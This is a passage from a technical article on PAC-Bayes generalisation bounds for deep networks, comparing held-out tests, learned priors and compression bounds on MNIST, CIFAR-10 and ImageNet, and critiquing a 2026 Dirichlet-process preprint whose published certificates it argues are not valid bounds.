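This formula has no KL(Q||P) term because the test examples did not influence the choice of h. An exact binomial calculation is tighter still. It gives the largest error rate p at which a classifier would have probability at least δ of making no more errors than this one did.

Dziugaite and Roy put the held-out bounds for their networks at around 3 per cent, compared with 16 to 22 per cent from PAC-Bayes. With 10,000 test images and δ = 0.025, the formula above gives 2.2 per cent for the ordinary 600-unit network and about 4 per cent for its stochastic version, whose PAC-Bayes bound is 16.1 per cent. Two errors on only 50 held-out images would also give 16.1 per cent by the same formula, or 13.7 per cent by the binomial calculation.

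Defenders of training-set bounds reply that these bounds require no held-out test data, so the learner can train on every example. This advantage is small on MNIST, where holding out 50 of 55,000 images would make no noticeable difference. It matters more when examples are scarce.

Foong and colleagues tested that case on synthetic tasks with 30 or 60 examples each. Each task was to classify points on a line into two classes defined by a random smooth function. To see how tight each kind of bound could get in principle, they used 80,000 practice tasks to tune the learning algorithm, the prior and the form of the bound. They then averaged the bounds over 1,024 new tasks, with δ = 0.1.

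The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than any held-out bound from the kl formula. They used 40 per cent of the examples to choose the prior and the rest to compute the bound, while the posterior could depend on all the examples. But the binomial calculation, with 40 per cent of the examples for training and 60 per cent for testing, gave the tightest bounds. With one error on 18 test examples, the kl formula gives a bound of 24.4 per cent and the binomial calculation gives 20.0 per cent. Even if the extra ln(2√m) in the PAC-Bayes-kl bound proved unnecessary, the bound for Q = P would only match the kl formula, so PAC-Bayes starts at a disadvantage to the binomial calculation.

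At the same 40 per cent split, however, the held-out method's classifiers had roughly twice the true error of the PAC-Bayes ones, because they had learned from 12 examples instead of 30. With so few examples, a user may have to choose between the better classifier and the better guarantee. In practice, users rarely have thousands of similar tasks on which to tune a bound, so their PAC-Bayes bounds will probably be looser than these.

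### Data that shift

Both kinds of certificate assume that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as future data. The PAC-Bayes proof uses this assumption when it treats the number of training errors as binomial.

Dependence between examples makes the bound too low. Suppose someone copies every MNIST training image once and sets m to 110,000. The training error and the KL divergence stay the same, the complexity term c halves, and the bound for the 600-unit network drops from 16.1 to 11.0 per cent, although the copies contain no new information. Several photographs of the same patient, or successive frames of a video, cause a milder version of this problem.

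If future data come from another distribution, the theorem does not bound the error on them. A network trained on white digits against black could misclassify most black digits against white, and its bound would still be correct for the original distribution. A user who can limit the size of the shift can still bound the error. For example, if at most 10 per cent of future images come from an unknown source and the rest from the original one, the error is at most 0.9 × 0.161 + 0.1, or 24.5 per cent. Otherwise the user needs labelled examples from the new source, and a few dozen are enough for a held-out test.

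### From the noisy network to a single network

The 16.1 per cent bound also applies to a classifier that few people would use. It limits only the average error of networks drawn from Q. If that average were 16.1 per cent, Markov's inequality would allow up to 32 per cent of the networks to be no better than guessing. The test error of 3.4 per cent suggests that the networks are better than that, but the theorem does not guarantee it. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) names this reliance on an average as a limitation of classical PAC-Bayes, since practitioners often need a single deterministic classifier.

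Derandomisation is the general name for methods that carry the bound over to such a classifier. The cheapest method, called disintegration, draws one network h from Q and keeps it. Rivasplata and colleagues proved a bound of this kind, which *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* restates. With the binary KL divergence it becomes

kl( ê(h) || e(h) ) ≤ ( ln( Q(h)/P(h) ) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / m,

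with probability at least 1−δ over the training set and the draw of h. The proof is short. Multiply exp(m·kl(ê(h)||e(h))) by P(h)/Q(h). Averaging the product over Q gives at most the average of the exponential over P, whose expected value is at most 2√m. Markov's inequality then yields the bound.

The average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over Q is KL(Q||P), so a typical draw has nearly the same bound as the whole stochastic network. If no weight of the 600-unit network has more noise than the prior, the standard deviation of this logarithm is at most √(2 × 5,144), or about 101 nats. The bound for a draw two standard deviations above the average would be about 0.4 percentage points higher, provided its training error was also near the average.

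The restrictions are a larger drawback. The user must fix the algorithm that produces Q in advance, because the inequality no longer covers all posteriors at once, and cannot draw many networks and keep the best without dividing δ among them. *A General Framework* replaces the logarithm with a Rényi divergence, a relative of the KL divergence, because the logarithm varies too much between draws to be a good training objective. Its order-2 version adds ln(8/δ²)/m, which is about 0.002 for 5,000 examples and δ = 0.05. When Q is close to the prior, however, the order-2 divergence is about twice the KL divergence, which would raise the 16.1 per cent bound to roughly 25 per cent.

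Disintegration does not reach the network that SGD found. As *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) points out, such bounds cover a classifier drawn at random, not one that somebody chose. To see what is missing for the SGD network h, split its true error as Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, split the average gap between true and training error:

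e(h) = ê(h) + [e(Q) − ê(Q)] + [ê(Q) − ê(h)] + [e(h) − e(Q)].

For the 600-unit network, ê(h) is 0.001. PAC-Bayes limits the first bracket to 0.133, and the second is about 0.027 on the training images. The third is the difference between the true errors of the two classifiers, which the training images do not determine. On the test images it is about −0.016, because the SGD network does better than its noisy version. A proof that noise does not reduce the true error, e(h) ≤ e(Q), would therefore give the SGD network the same 16.1 per cent bound. The test images already give a direct bound of 2.2 per cent on the SGD network's error, so there is no point in using them in place of a proof.

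Such an inequality holds for the network at the centre of Q if the loss is convex in the weights, by Jensen's inequality, but the error of a neural network is not convex. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) shows that the sum of the last two brackets is the exact correction needed to move from Q to its centre. The paper bounds this correction with measures of flatness, but only for losses that vary smoothly, which excludes the 0-1 loss.

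An older method uses margins to bound the error of the central network. It makes the noise so narrow that, for any input, no output of the network moves by more than a quarter of some margin γ. The central network's error is then at most the rate at which the noisy network classifies examples with a margin below γ/2, which PAC-Bayes can bound. But this requires far less noise than Dziugaite and Roy used, since theirs raised the training error from 0.1 to 2.8 per cent. Noise that narrow would make the KL divergence so large that the bound would be useless.

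A majority vote over Q is another deterministic classifier. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the networks in Q are wrong, so its error is at most 2e(Q). For the 600-unit network, this bounds the vote's error at 32.2 per cent, which is better than guessing. However, the vote requires many networks for every prediction, and the bound again does not cover the SGD solution.

### What the bound explains

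Dziugaite and Roy claim that SGD solutions on their version of MNIST lie near large regions of weight space with low average training error. Their bounds support this claim, and the comparison with random labels shows that a region this wide and this close to the initial weights is evidence of real learning.

The link to the SGD solution is weaker, because the optimiser moved the centre of Q away from that solution. Dziugaite and Roy found that the SGD weights were closer to the new centre than a typical draw from Q, but this test is easy to pass in so many dimensions. The result also doesn't show that SGD generally finds such regions. Dziugaite and Roy leave open whether SGD necessarily produces this structure under natural conditions. They suspect that one such condition is that the best possible classifier makes almost no errors on the task.

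Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, list five properties that a satisfying explanatory bound should have. Dziugaite and Roy's results compare with them as follows:

| Desired property | MNIST bounds |
|---|---|
| Small, ideally below 1 | Yes, 0.161 to 0.223 |
| Changes with width and depth as the error does | No, the bounds mostly rise while SGD test errors stay level or fall |
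| Applies to the unmodified SGD network | No |
| Grows with the share of random labels | Yes for true against fully random labels, with no test in between |
| Falls with more data as fast as the error does | Unknown, since every network had 55,000 examples |

The last property may not hold. Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks on MNIST subsets of different sizes and found that the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as m^0.4, while the test error fell as m^(−0.43). Dziugaite and Roy's KL divergence includes the squared distance divided by 2λ. If their posterior means moved in the same way and λ stayed fixed, this part of c would fall only as m^(−0.2). Four times as much data would then reduce it by 24 per cent and the test error by 45 per cent. The actual rate could be better because the PAC-Bayes objective pulls the means back towards the initial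 weights, but experiments at a single m cannot show whether it is.

### A learnable class that PAC-Bayes cannot cover

Livni and Moran, in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), prove that PAC-Bayes cannot account for all learning. Their classifiers are thresholds on the whole numbers from 1 to n, which label every number up to some k as −1 and every number above k as +1. A learner can pick any threshold consistent with the training data, and the number of examples it needs does not depend on n. Fewer than 50 are enough for an error below 25 per cent with 99 per cent confidence.

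But for any learning algorithm, sample size m and number N, once n is large enough there is a distribution of examples for which every prior fails, even one that depends on the distribution. Some threshold labels the examples correctly, yet with probability at least 1/16 over the training set, either KL(Q||P) exceeds N or the true error exceeds 1/4.

For example, suppose that a learner puts the threshold at the training point nearest the change of label, and that examples are spread evenly over the n numbers. The threshold can then land on roughly n/m different numbers. No prior gives much probability to all of them, so the KL divergence is typically about ln(n/m), which grows without limit as n increases. Restricting the learner to a coarse grid of thresholds solves the problem for this distribution, but the new learner does badly on a distribution whose examples all lie between two grid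 points. The hard distribution therefore has to depend on the algorithm. Livni and Moran find one for an arbitrary algorithm using Ramsey theory, which guarantees regular patterns in any sufficiently large structure.

This result does not conflict with the MNIST computation. It shows that for each algorithm some distribution is bad, while Dziugaite and Roy computed a bound for one algorithm on one data set. The general theorem also gives a large divergence only if n is still large after taking its logarithm m times. There are about 10^1888 possible images of 784 pixels with 256 grey levels, and the fifth successive natural logarithm of that number is already negative. With m = 55,000, the theorem therefore does not imply a large divergence for a domain of that size. It rules out a PAC-Bayes proof that every learnable class is learnable, but it does not rule out useful bounds on real images.

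### Uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter's main argument is more relevant to neural networks. It concerns uniform convergence, the approach behind the VC bounds, in which a single bound on the gap between training and true error holds for every classifier in a set. They show that this approach can fail even with the smallest possible set, which contains only the classifiers that the algorithm learns from typical training sets.

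In their linear example, each input has a few coordinates that carry the label and D coordinates of noise, with D much larger than m. After one step of gradient descent, the useful coordinates contribute +4 to the output for an example of class +1. The noise coordinates contribute about 32 on a training example, because the weights contain a copy of that example's noise. On a new example, the noise coordinates contribute a random amount with standard deviation 32√(m/D), which is 1 if D = 1,024m. The classifier therefore gets nearly all new examples right.

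Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes the output to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets all these examples wrong. The reversed data set is exactly as probable as the original, so a bound cannot exclude all such data sets as unlikely. A two-sided uniform bound must therefore allow a gap of almost 1, even though every classifier in the set has a tiny true error. Nagarajan and Kolter observed the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions.

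They extend the proof to two standard ways of applying PAC-Bayes bounds to a deterministic network. For the margin method, the bound must again be close to 1. For the method that adds the changes in error caused by the noise, they prove only that the bound is at least about 0.22. They describe the guarantees as nearly vacuous, but a bound of 0.22 would be well below the 0.5 error rate of guessing between two classes, so their proof does not establish that description for the second method.

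The proof does not cover bounds on the stochastic network itself, so the 16.1 per cent bound still holds. But it does weaken the case for using that bound to explain SGD. In the linear example, deleting the noise weights produces a classifier with a good bound, but no two-sided uniform bound extends to the original classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that compression or added noise may similarly remove the part of a real network that makes uniform convergence fail. This is a conjecture about deep networks, and their results also leave open whether explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, would avoid the problem.

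Negrea and colleagues reply that uniform convergence can still explain part of the success. They replace the learned classifier with a surrogate that has a higher training error but belongs to a well-behaved set, then bound the remaining differences separately. For linear regression with more features than examples, their surrogate is the solution the same algorithm would have found without noise in the labels. In an example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, discarding a few bits of information about the training data is enough to produce a suitable surrogate. Dziugaite and Roy's stochastic network could serve as the surrogate for the SGD network, but this would still require a bound on the difference between the two networks' true errors.

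### Whether PAC-Bayes can explain deep learning

In 2025, García-Pérez and colleagues wrote that PAC-Bayes in its current state was "very unlikely" to reveal why deep learning works so well. They were equally sceptical that it could explain double descent, where test error rises and then falls again as models grow. Their reason is that the KL penalty scales with the number of weights, while a network effectively uses far fewer dimensions.

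The published numbers only partly support this reason. A weight that does not matter can keep its prior distribution and add nothing to the divergence. In Dziugaite and Roy's results, the divergence grew much more slowly than the number of parameters. In García-Pérez and colleagues' own four-layer networks on CIFAR-10, KL(Q||P)/m with the exact objective rose only from 0.051 to 0.077 when the number of parameters grew 32-fold. But their larger networks collapsed to the prior and had vacuous bounds. Without a learned prior, current methods fail on deep networks, but the number of weights alone does not explain why.

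Others defend the opposite view. The title of the 2022 paper that reached a bound of 58.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 by compressing the network claims that such bounds are tight enough to explain generalisation. Lemire Paquin and colleagues (2026) argue more modestly that flatness measures based on perturbed weights are among the more promising predictors of the gap between training and test error in large experiments, and that PAC-Bayes is a natural way to turn them into guarantees.

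The two sides partly disagree about what counts as an explanation. Dziugaite and Roy's computation gives a sufficient reason why a noisy version of the 600-unit network errs on at most 16.1 per cent of new images, which no VC bound does. It does not explain why the actual error is near 3 per cent, or why SGD ends up close to a region of weights with such low error. A tighter bound would help explain the error rate, but no bound computed after training can explain where SGD ends up, because that is a question about the training process.

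## Obtaining tighter bounds since 2017

In Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 results, nearly all of the gap between the training error and the bound comes from KL(Q||P). Most later progress has therefore come from reducing that divergence. One approach trains the prior on data so that it lies close to the posterior. Another replaces the Gaussian distributions with a code for describing the network, so the divergence becomes the length of that description in bits.

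### Differentially private priors

The standard theorem requires a prior that does not depend on the m examples in the bound. Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, showed that a weak dependence is allowed at a price. Differential privacy is a condition from data protection that limits the influence of any single record on a random output. A random procedure for choosing the prior is ε-differentially private if replacing one training example changes the probability of any set of outcomes by a factor of at most e^ε. For such a prior, with probability at least 1−δ and for all Q,

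kl( ê(Q) || e(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q||P) + ln(4√m/δ) ) / m + ε²/2 + ε√( ln(4/δ) / (2m) ).

The proof compares the actual situation with one in which the prior came from a separate training set. Maurer's theorem applies in the second situation, with any failure probability δ₀. A known result on private procedures then bounds the failure probability in the actual situation by e^k·δ₀ + δ/2, where k = ε²m/2 + ε√(m ln(4/δ)/2). Choosing δ₀ = e^(−k)·δ/2 makes this sum equal to δ and increases the logarithm in Maurer's bound by k + ln 2. Dividing by m gives the formula above.

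At m = 55,000 and δ = 0.025, a privacy level of ε = 0.1 adds 0.0057 to the complexity term, the same as 310 nats of divergence. At ε = 1 it adds 0.507, or 27,900 nats, which is too much for a useful bound. The prior can therefore depend only weakly on the data. One private procedure draws the prior's mean from a Gibbs distribution, whose density is proportional to a fixed base density times exp(−τ × surrogate loss). If the loss has a range of 1, a single draw has ε = 2τ/m, so a larger τ makes the mean fit the data better but weakens the privacy.

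Nobody can draw exactly from this distribution for a neural network, so Dziugaite and Roy used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a form of SGD that adds noise so that the distribution of the weights approaches the Gibbs distribution under certain conditions. They proved that a mean close enough to a private one is sufficient, but they could not measure how close their runs had come, so they had to assume for their numerical bounds that the runs had nearly converged.

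On ten-class MNIST, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a bound of 21 per cent for a stochastic network with a test error of 12 per cent. Fitting the posterior more closely to the data reduced the test error to 7 and then 6 per cent, but raised the bound to 35 and then 65 per cent. An older bound by Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor gave 26 per cent for the first network and 100 per cent for the other two. It replaces the KL divergence with an upper bound that depends only on the number of training examples, m, and on τ, which controls how closely the posterior fits the data. It therefore has to allow for the overfitting that the same τ would cause on random labels.

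### Splitting the training data

A simpler method, which requires no new theorem, is to train the prior's mean on some of the examples and compute the bound on the rest. The user can still train the posterior on all the examples.

The drawback of reserving data for the prior is that it reduces m. If half the data is reserved, each nat of divergence adds twice as much to c. For the 600-unit network, splitting the data in half would lower the bound only if the divergence fell from 5,144 nats to less than about 2,560, assuming the same training error on the remaining half.

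In practice the divergence falls much further. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the prior's mean on half of MNIST by ordinary minimisation of the cross-entropy, using dropout (randomly switching off units) to prevent overfitting. The table gives their ten-class results for the quadratic objective:

| Network | Prior mean | KL(Q\|\|P)/m | Test error of the prior mean | Stochastic test error | Certificate |
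|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Random | 0.1383 | 0.879 | 0.092 | 0.316 |
| Fully connected | Learned | 0.0010 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Convolutional | Random | 0.1039 | 0.948 | 0.051 | 0.217 |
| Convolutional | Learned | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.016 |

On CIFAR-10 they used convolutional networks with 9, 13 and 15 layers and up to about 13 million parameters. Their best certificate was 0.167, for the 15-layer network with a prior trained on 70 per cent of the data. That network's test error was 0.148, close to the 0.141 of an ordinary network of the same design. When the prior was trained on half the data, the best certificate for the 15-layer network was 0.195.

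These certificates for learned priors are probably slightly too low. For the best CIFAR-10 network, the published training error is 0.1548, so a certificate of 0.1667 corresponds to c = 0.00052. The published KL(Q||P)/m accounts for 0.0003 of this, leaving about 0.0002 for the logarithmic term. But only 15,000 images remained for the bound, and with m = 15,000 that term is at least ln(2√m)/m = 0.00037, which δ makes larger. The numbers fit if the calculation divided by all 50,000 training images. In that case the divergence is about 15 nats, and dividing by 15,000 gives a certificate of about 0.176 at δ = 0.025. The same correction would raise the two MNIST certificates to about 0.032 and 0.017. They would still be far below those for random priors.

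### Whether a learned prior is a held-out test in disguise

In both learned-prior rows of the MNIST table, the stochastic network is no better than the prior's mean. Nearly all the learning took place while training the prior, on images that are not used to compute the bound. The remaining 30,000 images served much the same purpose as a held-out test set.

Testing the prior means directly would have given tighter bounds. If they have the same error on the 30,000 remaining images as on the test images, the held-out formula from the previous section, with δ = 0.025, bounds their true errors by 0.0225 and 0.0121, compared with the published certificates of 0.028 and 0.016. For the CIFAR-10 network, whose prior mean has a test error of 0.149, the formula gives 0.157 on 15,000 images under the same assumption. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* makes the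 same objection using Hoeffding's inequality, which is looser. On CIFAR-10, applying this inequality to the prior alone matched or beat earlier PAC-Bayes bounds with data-dependent priors. The paper concludes that such bounds explain no more about generalisation than the prior does.

A posterior that learns more than the prior has a looser certificate. For the nine-layer CIFAR-10 network, with half the data used to train the prior, training the posterior on the λ form reduced the test error from the prior's 0.252 to 0.231 and gave a certificate of 0.373. Training it on the square-root bound gave a test error of 0.254 and a tighter certificate of 0.290.

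*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* argues that a held-out test keeps the test examples out of training, whereas a PAC-Bayes posterior can use the whole sample for training. To certify a classifier with the tightest guarantee, the paper recommends using most of any extra data to train a better classifier and keeping a small part for a held-out estimate. But that estimate shows only that the classifier generalises, while the distance from prior to posterior can offer insight into the training algorithm.

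A linear example in the paper shows that a data-dependent prior is sometimes necessary. It adapts Nagarajan and Kolter's problem, in which most input coordinates are noise that accumulates in the weights. The learner goes through 100 examples once, with a step size of 1/t at example t. For the λ form of the bound with a fixed λ, even the best prior chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution gives a vacuous bound on average, because the noise in a particular sample cannot be predicted from the distribution. If the prior may also depend on the first 24 examples, the average bound is about 0.15.

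The difference comes from the step sizes. Example t contributes noise with a variance proportional to 1/t², so the first 24 examples account for about 98 per cent of the total. A prior chosen using those examples can therefore account for most of the noise in the final weights, and 76 of the 100 examples are still left for the bound.

The paper then tests whether SGD behaves similarly. It fixes the posterior's mean at the weights SGD finds on all the data, and centres the prior at the weights from a run on an initial part of the data. The two runs share their random initialisation and first steps. On MNIST, conditioning on the initial part made the final weights much more predictable, and the best bound was about 11 per cent. The bound became looser the longer SGD trained, which suggests that late training moves the weights in ways that the run on the initial part does not predict.

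This is a real finding about SGD that a held-out test could not have produced. The reply is less convincing as a defence of the tightest certificates. Their small divergence shows that the posterior stayed close to the trained prior, but it does not explain why the prior itself predicts well.

### Code length instead of a Gaussian divergence

Compression bounds can avoid this objection because they do not need a prior trained on the same data. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, start with a fixed code that writes each network in some set as a string of bits. They give a network with an l-bit description a prior probability proportional to π(l)·2^(−l), where π is any probability distribution over lengths. At most 2^l networks can have descriptions of l bits, so these values add up to at most 1. If Q puts all its probability on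 one network with an l-bit description, then

KL(Q||P) ≤ l·ln 2 + ln(1/π(l)).

With π uniform over all lengths up to 2^72 bits, the last term is only 50 nats. The bound applies to a single deterministic network, but to the compressed network rather than the original.

Each bit of a compressed file adds 0.69 nats to the KL term, so the 5,144 nats for Dziugaite and Roy's 600-unit network correspond to a file of about 930 bytes. At 32 bits per weight, the network takes up 1.9 megabytes. To match the 2017 bound, a compression scheme would have to shrink it about 2,000-fold without adding many training errors.

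Zhou and colleagues used existing compression methods. Pruning sets most weights to zero, and quantisation rounds the rest to a few shared values. The description then consists of the positions of the non-zero weights, the list of shared values and an index into that list for each remaining weight. If the network tolerates small changes to its weights, some of this description is unnecessary. Zhou and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the non-zero weights to subtract part of this excess from the description length, as in Hinton and van Camp's argument.

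Their result was the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. It bounded the test error at 96.5 per cent, while random guessing is wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. On MNIST, which has ten classes, their bound was 46 per cent. They also proved a converse, that if a learning algorithm tends to overfit, its outputs cannot be compressed beyond a certain limit. In their experiments, networks that overfitted more needed longer descriptions.

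### Training in a random subspace

Pruning starts with a network trained in the usual way. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* instead restricts training so that there is less to describe. It writes the D weights of the network as

θ = θ₀ + Aw,

where θ₀ is the initialisation, A is a fixed random matrix and w is a vector of only d numbers, with d much smaller than D. Since θ₀ and A do not depend on the training data, the description has to contain only w.

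Training also rounds each entry of w to one of L values, which it learns at the same time. Arithmetic coding, a method that gives frequent values shorter codes, then describes the whole vector in at most

⌈d·H⌉ + L(16 + ⌈log₂ d⌉) + 2 bits,

where H is the entropy of the rounded values in bits per entry. The middle term covers the list of L values and their frequencies. For example, with d = 3,000, L = 7 and H = 2, the description has 6,198 bits, or about 4,300 nats. On CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, c would be about 0.086, and a network without training errors would have a bound of 8.3 per cent.

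However, a network with so few adjustable numbers usually makes many training errors. Raising d reduces these errors but lengthens the description, so an intermediate d gives the best bound. The user may search for the best d and L after seeing the data, because including these settings adds only a few bits to the description.

Without using training data in the prior, this method reduced the best compression bound on ten-class MNIST from 46 to 11.6 per cent. On CIFAR-10, where the method of Zhou and colleagues had given a vacuous bound, it gave a bound of 58.2 per cent. On ImageNet, it reduced the bound only from 96.5 to 93.5 per cent.

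θ₀ can also come from a network trained on another data set. This shortens the description, and the prior remains independent of the examples in the bound. The bounds also respond to structure in the data. Shuffling the pixels of the images made the networks harder to compress and the bounds worse. Networks built to treat rotated images consistently had better bounds on rotated digits.

The paper presents these results as evidence that compressibility explains generalisation. *Position* (2025), an audit of generalisation measures, disagrees on two grounds. First, the compressed networks make many training errors, whereas ordinary deep networks often make almost none. A bound that trades a large training error for a short description may therefore reflect the quality of the compression scheme more than the reason the original network generalises. Second, the audit found that the KL divergence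 stayed almost flat as the training set grew.

If the divergence stays flat as m grows, the bound still improves because c falls as 1/m. But that improvement comes only from dividing by m, so the complexity measure does not help explain why more data help. The audit's criticism does not apply to every PAC-Bayes bound. On two-class versions of three image data sets, a bound based on marginal likelihood (the probability that the prior assigns to the training labels) was tight and ranked the data sets correctly.

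### Compression bounds for language models

Compression bounds can also cover language models, but they then usually limit the average cross-entropy of next-token predictions on new text rather than an error rate. A token is a word or part of a word. The cross-entropy again needs an upper limit, which can be obtained by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. If the uniform distribution has a weight of 0.1 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, every token has a probability of at least 0.000002, so the loss is at most about 13.1 nats.

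Tokens in the same document depend on one another, so a theorem for independent examples must use the number of documents as its sample size. Describing a model with a billion weights at 4 bits each takes 2.8 billion nats, so c would exceed 1 unless there were at least that many documents. Rounding the weights is therefore not enough for models of this size. A useful bound needs either a theorem that allows dependent tokens as examples or much stronger compression, for example by describing only a small, restricted change to initial weights that do not depend on the data in the bound.

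### A proposal based on Dirichlet processes

In October 2026, the preprint *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) reported much lower bounds without a data split. Its certificates range from 8.8 to 16.1 per cent for six networks with 7,850 to 4.2 million parameters on ten-class MNIST. If they were valid, the best would beat the 11.6 per cent from compression, and the penalty would not depend on network size.

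The method places the prior on data distributions instead of weights, using a Dirichlet process, which generates random probability distributions. Drawing a data distribution from the process and training a network on it gives random weights, whose distribution is P. Updating the process with the training examples and repeating these steps gives Q. Applying the same training algorithm to both processes cannot increase the KL divergence, so KL(Q||P) is at most the divergence between the processes.

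That step is correct, but the next one is not. To get a number, Vashishtha divides the input space into 256 cells and computes the divergence between the two processes over them. Grouping inputs into cells also discards information, so the result is again at most the full divergence. The certificate requires the cell divergence to be at least KL(Q||P), but the argument does not guarantee this. Using the full divergence instead would make the bound vacuous, because it is infinite when the prior process has a continuous base distribution. In that case, distributions drawn from the updated process give positive probability to the exact training images, while those drawn from the original process almost never do.

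The mistake is clearest when the partition has a single cell, which the theorem allows. The divergence is then zero, so with 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the theorem would limit the true error of any network to its training error plus 0.9 percentage points. A network that had memorised random labels would have a certified error bound of about 1 per cent, but a true error of 90 per cent.

The published figures have the same problem, so they do not count as bounds. For every network, the certificate equals the training error plus 8.70 points. The cells divide the images without regard to their labels, so the penalty would be the same on random labels.

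### Best bounds by data set

The lowest figures in the 2022 comparison by *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* all come from its own method. Each limits the 0-1 error, in per cent:

| Data set | Guessing | Prior without training data | Prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten classes | 90 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90 | 32.8 | 10.1 |
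| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 58.2 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 99 | 94.6 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 99.9 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

García-Pérez and colleagues (2025) used random Gaussian priors and obtained bounds of 31.5 per cent on MNIST and 73.8 per cent on CIFAR-10, both looser than those in the third column. The objection about held-out tests applies to the fourth column. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, only the bounds with a trained prior are far below the error of random guessing.

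Bounds for two-class MNIST should be ranked separately because it is a different task. For that task, the 2022 comparison lists Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 bound of 16.1 per cent and a bound of 2.2 per cent from a 2019 preprint by Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvari. The second figure is doubtful. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* describes the preprint's network as having ten outputs, and therefore ten classes, and gives its bound as 2.3 per cent. It also reports that an attempt to reproduce this result with the same architecture gave 30.3 per cent, even after correspondence with the preprint's authors. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the preprint, later reported 31.6 per cent for a network of that shape with a random prior. If the doubtful entry is excluded, Dziugaite and Roy's bound is the lowest for two-class MNIST in the comparison.
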